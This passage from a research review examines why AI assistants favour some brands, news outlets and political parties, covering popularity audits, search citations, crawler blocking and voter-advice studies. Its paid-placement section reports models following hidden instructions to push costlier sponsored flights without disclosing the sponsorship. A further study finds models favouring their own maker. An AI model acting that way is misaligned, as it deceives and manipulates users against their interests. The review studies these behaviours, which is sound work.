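mention rate = a + b × log₁₀(1 + monthly searches),

in which *b* is the number of percentage points by which the mention rate rises when searches rise tenfold. The slope *b* was 0.87 with search-off (answers from the model's memory) and 0.89 with search-on. A brand that people look up 100,000 times a month thus appeared in almost two more answers per hundred than a brand they look up 1,000 times.

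Two answers in a hundred is a larger figure than it seems, because every brand's rate is a share of all the answers in its sector and is therefore low. A maker of padel rackets, for example, suits only one of the 20 sports questions, so its mention rate could hardly exceed 5 percent. Relative figures are more informative. With search on, among brands whose websites the team had identified, the best-known fifth were named or cited 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the system. (A brand is cited when its own site is among the answer's sources.) Gemini's slope was about three times Perplexity's, mainly because Gemini names more brands. Relative to each system's own average, the slopes for mentions were nearly the same.

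Popularity leaves most of the variation in mention rates unexplained. Its correlation with mention rate was positive and significant in 23 of 24 combinations of system, sector and search setting, but never exceeded 0.47.

Besides bias, the slope can also reflect the range of products each brand sells. A large sports brand may sell shoes, rackets and gym clothes, and so suit many of the 20 questions, while a small one may sell only treadmills. Mentions would then rise with popularity even if the assistant judged every product on its merits. Monaco and colleagues recognise that their audit can't distinguish a preference for a brand's name from a preference for its products, and propose comparing mentions with an independent inventory of products that match the request.

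#### Search and buyer descriptions

On average, web search did not change the advantage of popular brands, although the team had expected it to reduce that advantage because a system that reads pages needn't rely on memory. The advantage grew in some cases and shrank in others. With search on, GPT's slope for insurance rose from 0.71 to 1.52, while Perplexity's slope for sport fell from 0.79 to 0.45.

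Search may not have helped partly because the model writes the search queries. In travel, 45 percent of the best-known brands that GPT mentioned were in its first query, before it had read any pages, compared with 7 percent of the least-known ones. In insurance, the shares were only 8 and 1 percent.

Describing the buyer lowered the slope somewhat. The slope was 0.98 without a description, 0.80 when the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible, and 0.85 when the description instead mentioned value for money or quality. It was 0.89 when the description kept the tight budget but changed the buyer's stage of life or experience, though that difference from 0.98 could be chance. The largest changes were in sport, where Gemini's slope fell from 2.02 to 1.19 for a parent who had just taken up sport and wanted to save money.

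Monaco and colleagues suggest that a description of the buyer makes the assistant match brands to a budget and a situation instead of listing the names that come up first. This is plausible, but the slope is in percentage points, so it would also fall if the answers named fewer brands. GPT's slope for insurance rose instead, from 0.91 to 1.59, for a buyer willing to pay for quality.

### The same page under different names

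The same team then ran an experiment that held the content fixed. They chose 24 of the questions and collected five real product pages for each. Four models, the three from the audit plus DeepSeek V3.2, read and ranked each set of five pages. The researchers changed only the brand and product names on one page in each set, the target. For the question about running shoes, the target was an ASICS page, which also appeared under the names of Nike, Mizuno and Kervino, an invented brand.

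For each set of names, the table shows how many places higher the target ranked than it did under an invented brand and product name, averaged over all 24 questions.

| Names on the page | Running-shoe example | Places gained |
|---|---|---|
| Its own brand and product | ASICS, real shoe | 0.44 |
| Its own brand, invented product | ASICS, invented shoe | 0.30 |
| A better-known brand, invented product | Nike, invented shoe | 0.24 |
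| A less-known brand, invented product | Mizuno, invented shoe | 0.19 |

The page's average rank was 3.21 under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, a drop of 0.44 places (interval 0.23 to 0.69). All four models ranked it lower under invented names. For comparison, showing the page last of the five instead of first lowered its rank by 0.27 places.

The last two rows separate familiarity from popularity. Moving from an unknown brand to a little-known real one gained 0.19 places. Moving from there to a famous one gained another 0.05, which could easily be chance, even though people searched for the famous brand about 240 times as often on average. The interval for this second gain extends up to 0.22 places, so a small effect of fame among known brands remains possible. But the experiment gives good evidence of familiarity bias and almost none of popularity bias when the content is the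 same.

If fame adds little once a model has a page to read, the slope in the audit probably arises mostly earlier, when the model recalls names or writes its queries, or else reflects differences in what the brands sell. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers supplied all five pages.

One possible flaw is that the models could recognise some pages even with the names removed. When asked to guess the brand, they were right in 38 percent of cases. But the real names gave no larger an advantage on the pages they recognised, so recognition is unlikely to explain the main result. It may have affected the gain from the real product name, which came mostly from recognisable pages.

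The team also tested whether a company could make up the difference by writing better. Three kinds of rewrite kept all the facts and changed only the layout or style. They moved the page by 0.02 places on average, and the interval excludes a gain of more than 0.05. A lesser-known company should therefore expect very little from polishing its page, at least when the assistant already has the page to read.

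### One known brand among nine invented ones

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price, rating and number of reviews. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. When asked to recommend one product, the models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. With no preference, they would have chosen it about 67 times. The result was the same in English and Chinese, and for charging cables and batteries.

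The preference mostly disappeared when the rival was better. In a choice between two products, models recommended an invented brand with clearly better attributes about 97 percent of the time. When the two products were equal, models chose the invented brand 4 to 6 percent of the time. With the smallest advantage tested, that rose to 64 to 80 percent, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. Chu and Hou estimate by interpolation that an average rating 0.075 stars higher, or a price 7 percent lower, would be enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time.

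Those thresholds are averages over models that behaved very differently. With a rating advantage of a tenth of a star, the invented brand won 92 percent of choices with GPT-4o-mini and 83 percent with Gemini, but only 22 percent with Claude. Even with a much larger advantage, it won no more than about 43 percent with Claude. So a new brand with slightly better ratings would usually beat CeraVe on two of these models and lose to it on the third.

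Chu and Hou also shifted recommendations by adding persuasive claims, including fabricated evidence, to a product's description. Monaco and colleagues' rewrites added no facts and had almost no effect. These results suggest that models respond much more to the claims and evidence in a description, true or not, than to its style.

The perfect score could reflect a preference for known names or a distrust of unknown ones. Chu and Hou argue against distrust because a small advantage was enough to overcome the effect, and distrust should have required a large one. They add that the advantage needed differed between Anker's cables and Duracell's batteries, which it shouldn't have if the models simply penalised every unknown name. However, the small advantage rules out only strong distrust, since a slight distrust of the unknown brand would produce the same choices as a slight preference for the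 known one. The difference between Anker and Duracell may also be due to the products rather than the brands.

Preferring the known name may also be reasonable. An established company is perhaps more likely to honour a warranty, and a name absent from the model's training data could belong to a seller who doesn't exist. Two products with equally good descriptions are therefore not necessarily equally good choices. If they are, choosing the better-known one doesn't hurt the buyer, but the new company is passed over every time.

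### Why the effects differ so much in size

The same slight preference could explain both the total monopoly found in one experiment and the shift of less than half a place found in the other. Suppose a model scores five products for quality and adds 3 points for a known name. If all five score 70 and only one is known, that one gets 73 and ranks first every time. If they score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the one with 70 is known, it gets 73 and stays third.

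In the first case the bonus decides every result because nothing else differs. A bonus of 30 points would produce the same record, so 670 wins out of 670 show that a preference exists but very little about how strong it is. Choosing a single item makes this worse, because someone who sees only the recommendation can't tell a narrow win from a large one.

Ranking all the items records smaller movements, but only if the items differ to begin with. Chu and Hou had models rank ten products as well. When a product had middling attributes, it came 1.5th on average under the real name and 5.6th under an invented one, a gap of four places. Monaco and colleagues' pages described genuinely different products, so the name had to compete with other reasons to prefer one page. In Chu and Hou's data, too, the product's attributes accounted for 82 percent of the variation in rank and the brand for only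 1.2 percent. (Those percentages depend on the researchers' choice to make the attributes range from very good to very bad.)

Real advice falls between the two designs. Products are never identical, but an assistant answering from memory may have little information that distinguishes two accounting programs, so even a slight preference for the familiar one could decide the recommendation each time. The shop owner would do better to ask for several programs, or to describe needs that only some of them meet.

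### Search interest and brand salience

Malthouse and colleagues' study of September 2026 appears to contradict the Italian audit, because it reports very limited evidence of popularity bias. The team asked six models about cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises, with search turned off. They then looked for market features that predict a brand's prominence, which they measured by weighting each mention by its place in the list.

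The study measured popularity by *salience*, the market research firm Kantar's figure for how readily a brand comes to mind. Salience had little connection with prominence. The two most salient cruise lines, Carnival and Royal Caribbean, were prominent, but so was Viking, with less than half their salience. The models almost never named Disney, though it was more salient than Viking. For drills and jackets, the models tended to favour more expensive brands, such as Milwaukee and Patagonia, over mass-market ones, such as Black+Decker and Eddie Bauer. Parikh found a similar preference for specialist brands.

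Five other measures of attention did rise with prominence across 82 brands: advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google searches and Wikipedia page views. They also rose with one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The researchers therefore used *ridge regression*, a method that shrinks unstable estimates towards zero. Search interest was the strongest predictor, followed by online conversation, and the other three contributed almost nothing. Without the shrinkage, search interest was still clearly the strongest, but press mentions came second.

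The conflict with the audit comes mostly from how popularity is defined. Monaco and colleagues measured it by Google searches, the measure that best predicts prominence in the American data. If Malthouse and colleagues had called search interest "popularity", they would have reported a popularity effect. Salience data were also available only for leading brands, and the figures for drills dated from 2022.

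Neither study shows that searches cause mentions. People may search for a brand because it is good, or because they are already discussing it, and that discussion may be what ends up in the training text. Advertising spending has little predictive value of its own here, but it might still work by making people search for a brand and talk about it.

### Popular brands lead, but not in proportion

Żatuchin found that larger brands tended to have higher average mention rates, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across the 47 brands of known size, mostly measured by annual revenue. Mention rates among the ten leading brands in each industry were still fairly even, and much more equal than the brands' sizes. In business software, the Gini coefficient was 0.19 for mention rates and 0.81 for size.

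The logarithm in Monaco and colleagues' formula shows how both can be true. Suppose three brands each have ten times as many searches as the one before, and each tenfold rise adds one point to the mention rate.

| Monthly searches | Share of searches | Mention rate | Mention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 3% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 4% | 44% |

The assistant mentions the most popular brand twice as often as the least popular one, while people search for it 100 times as often. Mentions are therefore spread much more evenly than searches, with a Gini coefficient of 0.15 compared with 0.59. The most popular brand gets more than an equal share of mentions, but small brands still get a larger share of mentions than of searches.

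Żatuchin's list also consists mainly of large companies, which the models presumably all know. The experiment with renamed pages suggests that the main disadvantage is being unknown. If so, differences among ten familiar names should be fairly small.

Monaco and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports, both in their title and when they describe a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Being mentioned would make popular brands still more popular only if it brought them a larger share of attention than they already have, or won them customers in some other way that builds over time. The audit took place on a single day and didn't follow the brands afterwards.

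The audit may still understate how much less often assistants name little-known brands, because it includes only brands that at least one system named five or more times in its 1,600 answers on that sector. If the best-known 20 of 100 brands have a mention rate of 3 percent and the others 1 percent, the best-known fifth appears 2.1 times as often as the average brand. If 100 obscure brands that the assistant never names are then added, the best-known fifth grows to 40 brands with an average rate of 2 percent, the overall average falls to 0.7 percent, and the ratio rises to 2.9.

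The slope in percentage points could move the other way. When the team raised the threshold to ten mentions, which removed more of the rarely named brands, the slope rose from 0.87 to 1.05 with search off, so adding such brands might lower it. The threshold would also exclude well-known brands that the answers never mention, such as Craftsman, and leaving them out makes popularity look like a better predictor than it is.

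## How searched sources change which options are named

In Monaco and colleagues' audit, web search did not reduce the advantage of popular brands on average. Search can still change which options an answer names, because the web covers some options far better than others. For example, search may help a new accounting program that has many reviews, but may not if its only reviews are on sites that block AI companies.

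### From the question to the list

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, recorded what happens between question and answer. They sent 651 questions about home internet in the United States to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, 13 times each, and saved the search queries that the models wrote. For ChatGPT they also obtained the ranked list of pages that came back. (They used small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, through the API.)

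The model first decides whether to search. In three months of daily questions, 31 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained no link, and the recorded searches suggest that the model usually hadn't searched for those answers. Without a search, it can only name options that it learned about in training.

When the model searches, it writes its own queries. ChatGPT's model wrote about four per question and put a brand that the user hadn't mentioned into 28 percent of them. It wrote a brand into its queries in 67 percent of cases if it would have recommended that brand from memory, compared with 11 percent otherwise. The model may therefore search for a famous accounting program by name, while an unknown one has to appear in the results for a general query like "accounting software small shop". Gemini's model added brands to only 5 percent of its queries.

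The search system then returns pages, about 26 per question for ChatGPT. An option can drop out here because the sites that discuss it block the crawler or because their pages don't match the queries. Chance matters too, since two runs of the same question on the same day shared only 3 percent of their queries and 15 percent of their cited pages. A high Google ranking helps little, because 97 percent of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries.

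The model then cited about three of the 26 pages it had received. It cited 44 percent of the pages ranked first but only 3.5 percent of those ranked 11th to 20th. The order itself has some effect. When Chen and Koudas showed the same eight sources in different orders, ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60 percent of answers when that source came first and 43 percent when it came last. The order did not affect which sources Gemini's model cited.

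The model draws on its memory again when it writes the answer. In 46 percent of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the pages it cited named that brand. Some of these names may come from pages that the model read but didn't cite. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) also models two routes to a mention, one through retrieved pages and one without any citation.

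If the two routes were independent, an option's mention rate would be

mention rate = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − r × u),

where *m* is the chance that the model names the option from memory, *r* the chance that the search returns a page about it, and *u* the chance that the answer then takes the name from that page. Suppose *u* is 0.4 for every program. A famous program with *m* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6 has a mention rate of 62 percent, and a new one with *m* = 0 and *r* = 0.3 has a rate of 12 percent. If sites then block so many pages that both values of *r* fall by two thirds, the famous program drops to 54 percent and the new one to 4.

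These numbers are invented, but Chen and Koudas found a similar difference. For large internet providers, a cited third-party page that named the provider made the odds that ChatGPT mentioned it about 4 times as high. For small business-software vendors, which the model had little information about, the odds were about 40 times as high. Losing sources should therefore reduce mentions of little-known options most.

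Assistants also differ in whose pages they cite. Providers' own websites received 64 percent of ChatGPT's citations but only 17 percent of Gemini's. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that the engines it studied cited mostly third-party sites and seldom companies' own. An option whose provider publishes a lot about it should therefore be named more often by some assistants than by others.

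### The Communist Party in Japan's 2026 election

The best-known claim that sources decide what an assistant recommends comes from a study of Japan's Lower House election of February 8, 2026, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026). In the last week before the election, Miyazaki and Hall questioned five models about the party vote, in which people choose a party rather than a candidate. Eleven parties were standing.

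Each invented voter was a man or a woman, lived in a town or the countryside in one of eleven regions, and held either no stated view or one view out of 24, a left-leaning and a right-leaning one on each of twelve issues. That makes

2 genders × 2 kinds of area × 11 regions × 25 policy conditions = 1,100 profiles.

Miyazaki and Hall sent all 1,100 profiles to each model every day for seven days (five for GPT-4o Mini), which gives the 36,300 profiles they report. In the prompt, they listed all eleven parties, told the model to search the web and asked it to write the name of one party on the first line. Because the prompt named every party, the experiment measures which party a model recommends, not which parties it mentions. The parties were always listed in the same order, with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) first and the Communist Party fifth.

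The table shows how much stating a left-leaning view raised the share of answers that recommended the Communist Party, in percentage points, compared with stating no view. The last column averages the effects across all twelve issues.

| Model | Keep the pacifist constitution | Ban corporate donations | Cut tax on food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | +54 | +34 | +5 | +29 |
| GPT-5 Mini | +66 | +85 | −7 | +53 |
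| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +37 | +88 | +6 | +48 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web only | +97 | +98 | −2 | +60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, web and X | +98 | +100 | 0 | +59 |

All five models shifted strongly towards recommending the Communist Party, though not on every issue. The party gained almost no recommendations when voters wanted a lower tax on food or more foreign workers. Support for amending the constitution raised recommendations of the LDP by 50 to 68 points. Gender had the largest effect of the voter's personal characteristics, changing the LDP's share by at most 7 points.

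When the voter stated no view, GPT-5 Mini declined to recommend a party in 55.3 percent of answers and Gemini in 66.0 percent. The two versions of Grok never declined, and GPT-4o Mini hardly ever did. These three models recommended the LDP in 41 to 50 percent of these answers, while no model recommended the Communists in more than 7.3 percent. So a general bias toward the left cannot explain the result.

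Policy fit does not explain the Communist Party's share of recommendations either. On every left-leaning position it took, at least one other party agreed with it, most often the Social Democratic Party. On the constitution, the Social Democrats and Reiwa Shinsengumi were as far to the left as the Communists. If a model had chosen evenly among these three, each would have received a third of the recommendations. The Communist Party received about 39 percent from Gemini, which is close to a third, but about 99 percent from the web-only version of Grok.

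A slight preference might be enough to produce this, as with the identical skincare products, because the model could name only one party. The results on relations with China are harder to explain as a tie-break, because the Communist Party had told a newspaper survey that it was neither for nor against closer relations, while the Social Democrats and the Innovation Party were in favour. When voters wanted cooperation with China, Communist recommendations still rose by 60 points in GPT-5 Mini and 42 in Gemini, but they barely changed in the other three models.

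### Does the open website explain the result?

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models can access. The Communist Party's website, which includes its daily newspaper *Akahata*, is fully open. Major Japanese newspapers use a file called *robots.txt* to tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, though compliance is voluntary. In their view, the models read the party's version of events because they can't access independent reporting.

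The citations give this some support. The Communist Party's site was the second or third most cited domain for each of the four models that regularly gave links. Gemini gave links in only 0.1 percent of answers. Party websites were the most common type of source in 42 percent of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers were the most common in 13 percent.

Grok doesn't fit the explanation. It recommended the Communist Party more readily than any other model, even though its most common type of source was national newspapers, which appeared in 48 percent of the web-only version's answers. That version cited the business newspaper Nikkei more than any other domain, and it also cited Asahi and Yomiuri. Grok evidently had at least some access to the newspapers, although a link doesn't prove that a model read the whole article. In the Japan Newspaper Publishers & Editors Association's *Statement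 on Protecting News Content in Generative AI* (2025), publishers complain that members' articles appear as references despite the blocks. Miyazaki and Hall themselves write that broad enforcement would cut AI search off from the newspapers that Grok relies on.

Miyazaki and Hall also tested whether models can tell a party's pages from journalism. Four models labelled 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times with search and 100 times without. The addresses belonged to seven newspapers, six broadcasters, eleven parties and six decoys, such as a university and a pop group. The models almost always recognised the newspapers and broadcasters. They seldom called most of the party pages news, but in one case a model did so more than 90 percent of the time. Readers could therefore easily take the abstract's statement that models "frequently misclassify" the party newspaper too broadly.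 Miyazaki and Hall add that calling *Akahata* news isn't clearly a mistake, because it has signed editorials and news articles like any other paper. The test also doesn't show whether models give more weight in their advice to pages they call news.

The two versions of Grok allow a more direct check, since they differ only in whether the model also searches the social network X. Adding X made it the most cited source, but no party's overall share changed by more than 1.9 points, and the Communist Party's fell by 1.0. The changes on single issues were larger and went in both directions. The Communist Party's gain among opponents of nuclear power fell from 91 to 67 points, while its gain among supporters of separate surnames for married couples rose from 28 to 46. Sources therefore do affect the recommendation, but the overall preference for the Communist Party remained after a large change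 in them.

#### With search switched off

On March 11, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with four of the models, with and without search. The preference for the Communist Party remained in all four without search, so current web pages don't fully explain it. Without search, the preference was as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini.

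In March 17 tests of more capable models, left-leaning views raised Communist recommendations in GPT-5.4 by 56 points with search and 60 without, in Grok 4.20 by 46 and 40, and in Claude Opus 4.6 by 43 and 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer in 96 of 100 cases without search, so its results can't be usefully compared. These figures are rough, because each run had 100 profiles and only four of them stated no view. With search on, the models could also find out who had won. Still, search probably didn't have a large effect, since the other three models' results were similar with and without it.

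Most of the preference must therefore come from what the models learned in training, except perhaps in GPT-5 Mini and the older Gemini. GPT-5 Mini also relied most on party websites, so the explanation from sources fits it best. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford University's APARC research centre, attributes the results to the sources that models can access, but this overstates the role of sources for the other models.

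An open website could still affect the recommendations through training, since a party that publishes a daily newspaper probably gives a model more text to learn from than its rivals do. Newspapers blocking OpenAI's crawler is a less likely cause, at least for GPT-4o Mini, because its knowledge ends in October 2023, about two months after OpenAI announced the crawler that sites can now block by name. Researchers could test the effect of search directly by removing the Communist Party's pages from the results and checking whether the recommendations change.

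### Blocking, licensing and the missing BBC

Blocking probably explains little of the Japanese result, but it is common enough to matter elsewhere. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites with those of sites known for misinformation. Sixty percent of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23 percent in September 2023. Among the misinformation sites, 9 percent did. If crawlers obey these files, the pages left for assistants to read will be less reliable on average.

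The clearest example of an option being absent after a block comes from Britain. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), a think tank press release, reports how often four assistants cited different news outlets in answers to 100 news queries. Here the outlets are the options, and citations are counted instead of mentions.

| Assistant | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% |
| Gemini | 0% |
| Perplexity | 36% |
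| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% |

The BBC is the most widely used and trusted news outlet in Britain, so a lack of popularity can't explain the zeros. It has tried to block AI companies from using its content, and IPPR believes ChatGPT is respecting this. Perplexity cited the BBC often, although the BBC had threatened to sue the company for using content without permission. So the effect of a block depends on how the AI company responds to it.

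Google cited the BBC in half of its AI Overviews and never in Gemini. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) describes a rule that probably contributed to this difference. A site can keep its pages out of the training of Gemini models by blocking Google-Extended, without affecting its place in Google's search results. But this doesn't keep it out of AI Overviews, and until 2026 a site could leave those only by giving up search traffic. Sites that blocked Google-Extended still appeared in 40 percent of the Overviews for searches where they ranked in the top ten, compared with 47 percent for sites that blocked nothing. Japanese publishers had the same difficulty, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese newspaper group demands government build system for blocking AI searches* (2026).

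Google has since given every site a way to leave AI Overviews without losing its rank in ordinary search. It opened the setting worldwide on August 31, 2026, and almost nobody seems to have used it. A week later, Google was still citing more than 99.5 percent of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers, and Liu found no sign of departures by mid-November. Most of these sites apparently object to training but want the visibility. (Liu infers this from citations, since only a site's owner can see the setting.)

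IPPR's other explanation is licensing. The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, appeared in 58 percent of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4 percent, GB News in 3, the Sun in 1 and the Daily Mail in none. The Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, at 53 percent, so its agreement with OpenAI probably doesn't fully explain its lead. IPPR, which campaigns for collective licensing, didn't compare outlets before and after they signed an agreement. Its headline finding that ChatGPT draws more on GB News than on the BBC rests on a difference of about three answers.

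### Paid placement

An assistant can also name an option more often because somebody pays for it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed companies' official documents and found that they generally describe advertisements as separate from the assistant's answer. Anthropic promises that Claude will carry no advertisements and that advertisers won't influence its responses. The review found no documented system that auctions places within an answer's text. Research on paid placement therefore shows what models do when someone instructs them to favour a sponsor. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini favours sponsors today.

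Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as travel assistants. An instruction hidden from the user encouraged but did not require the model to favour certain airlines. The model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a bias towards particular airlines can't explain the results. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

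In a second experiment, which comes closer to measuring mentions, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative. Grok always did, and GPT-5.1 did in about nine cases out of ten. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent of the time, leaving the user no way to tell a paid mention from an ordinary one.

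*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials, but in only 1.0 percent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The same request reduced the rate for the OpenAI models from 53 percent to zero. But the instructions had given the models both flights, so a table may help less when the assistant has to find the options itself.

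Such figures can be fragile. The team's first attempt at the replication found a sponsored recommendation rate of 4.7 percent, when they had expected about 65 percent, because the model judging the answers ran out of space before it reached a verdict.

Companies can also pay for visibility without a deal with the assistant's maker, by hiring someone to publish pages that the assistant is likely to find. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studied ten AI search platforms and found that many of the sites they repeatedly cited let anyone with an ordinary account publish. Test content placed on such sites appeared in both citations and answers. The researchers also bought one such commercial service, but a single purchase can't show how often these services work. Publishing new pages can get an option into the search results, whereas Monaco and colleagues' experiment found almost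 no effect from rewriting a page that the model already had.

### Assistants and their makers' products

An assistant might also favour its own maker without any payment. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this by telling models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were. They preferred the company that matched the identity they were given, so a false identity reversed the preference. The difference was large, at more than one standard deviation. Because the same model's preference changed with its stated identity, the preference can't come only from how good the companies are or how often they appear in training text.

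The experiment measured attitudes towards companies rather than shopping advice, so it doesn't show that Gemini names Google's products too often. It does give auditors a reason to test the consumer app, because the app's hidden instructions may include the name of the model's maker, which a plain request through the API may leave out.

Auditors would also need to compare assistants from different makers. When Chen and Koudas revealed the brand names in otherwise fixed product descriptions, the model behind ChatGPT, which is made by a Google competitor, placed Google Fiber in its top three 12 points more often. Gemini would show evidence of self-preference only if it favoured Google's products by more than rival assistants do, so the same 12-point gain would not be enough.

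## Suitable options that are left out

An option's fame and the sources the assistant searches affect whether an answer names it. But leaving an option out isn't harmful in itself, because many options don't fit the person who asks. In the earlier example, the assistant named three of twenty accounting programs. Of the seventeen it left out, eleven didn't meet the shop's needs and six did.

An *omission* occurs when an answer doesn't name an option that suits the person by an independent standard, meaning one that doesn't come from the assistant's own answers. The standard could be a list of prices and features, a medical guideline or a party's published positions. Without one, an auditor has no grounds for calling a missing option suitable.

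Some omissions are unavoidable. If an answer names *k* of *n* suitable options and favours none of them, each option has an

expected omission rate = 1 − k / n.

The reply to the shop owner named two of the eight suitable programs. An assistant that always picked two of the eight at random would omit each program from 75 percent of its answers. Chance could explain why a program is missing from 80 of 100 answers, but not why it is missing from all 100.

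### Why an option goes missing

A model may omit a suitable program because it has no information about the program. It may have the information but not mention the program, perhaps because it recalls better-known names more easily. Or it may rule the program out, for instance because it incorrectly classes the program as unable to handle online sales. Web search might supply missing information, and a more specific question might bring up a program that the model already has information about. Neither is sure to help if the model has misjudged the program.

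An auditor can separate ignorance from the other causes by asking about the option by name. In a new conversation, the auditor asks what the missing program does and what it costs. If the model gets this right, the auditor describes the shop and asks how well the program would suit it.

| Describes the option correctly? | Rates it for this person | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | – | The model doesn't know it |
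| Yes | High | The model knows it but doesn't bring it up |
| Yes | Low | The model judges it unsuitable |

A model can often guess from a program's name that it does bookkeeping, so the auditor should ask questions whose answers can't be guessed and include a few invented names as a check. The auditor should also turn search off, because an assistant that can look up any name will seem to know options it would never have found unprompted. Asking about a single program may suggest that the user likes it and so raise its rating. Asking the assistant to rate a list of programs that includes it avoids this.

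A less direct test is to ask the model about a kind of option, such as free programs, without naming the missing program. If the model then mentions that program, it must already have had information about it. Malthouse and colleagues did much the same when they described Craftsman's typical customer.

### Dutch voters and their parties

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tested whether chatbots match voters with the right parties (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It took policy statements from two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, and built fictitious voters whose views matched a particular party's profile. It then asked four chatbots which three parties suited each voter best.

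The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives the number of voters as 1,500. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report 200 voters per party, which would make about 3,000 in total.

This design gives each voter at least one suitable party, so the standard is unusually clear. The chatbots often put a different party first. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in over 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA.

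Fifteen parties held seats at the time (Reuters, *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, 2025). If each party had the same number of matching voters, perfect advice would have put these two parties first in 2 of 15 cases, or 13 percent.

The surplus meant fewer first places for nearly every other party. The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK almost never came first, even for voters whose views exactly matched theirs.

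However, the published percentages cover only first choices, so they don't separate leaving a party out from misjudging how well it fits the voter. A chatbot may still have named the CDA second or third. The authority later reported more broadly that chatbots almost never advise parties in the political centre, which suggests that they rarely named these parties second or third either. Only a count of all three places would give the omission rate.

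Chatbots seem to leave out the CDA because they misjudge which voters it suits. Lack of information about the party can't be the reason, since it has supplied several Dutch prime ministers. The authority describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which chatbots assign most progressive voters to GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones to the PVV. The press release overstates this effect when it adds that the same two parties come up whatever the user asks. The advice did follow the voter's side of the political spectrum, but it didn't distinguish between parties on the same side.

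Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model may settle on a party that fits the voter's side and "seems like a safe choice". Van der Burgt also said that models can fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues.

Such an error can matter little to the voter but a great deal to the party left out. Suppose a voter agrees with a small party on all 30 statements of a voting aid and with a larger, similar party on 27. If the chatbot recommends the larger party, the voter disagrees with the recommended party on only three statements. But if it does this for every such voter, the small party gets no recommendations. The error is harder to excuse for centrist voters, since someone with CDA views probably disagrees with the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA on many more than three statements.

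Popularity could explain part of the result, because polls showed the two favoured parties winning the most seats. But the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly often. Chatbots also do not always pass over the centre. In the University of Copenhagen experiment, models favoured the Moderates, a centre party.

To find out why the chatbots left out the CDA, the authority could ask the same chatbots to choose directly between the CDA and the PVV for a voter with CDA views. Choosing the CDA would mean that they could identify the better match but had not mentioned it, while choosing the PVV would mean that they had misjudged the fit.

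In local elections, a lack of training data is a more likely cause, because a party that stands in only one town leaves little text for a model to learn from. A March 12, 2026, headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page reports a warning from the Dutch regulator that chatbots leave out local parties ahead of municipal elections.

### Die Linke and BSW in Germany

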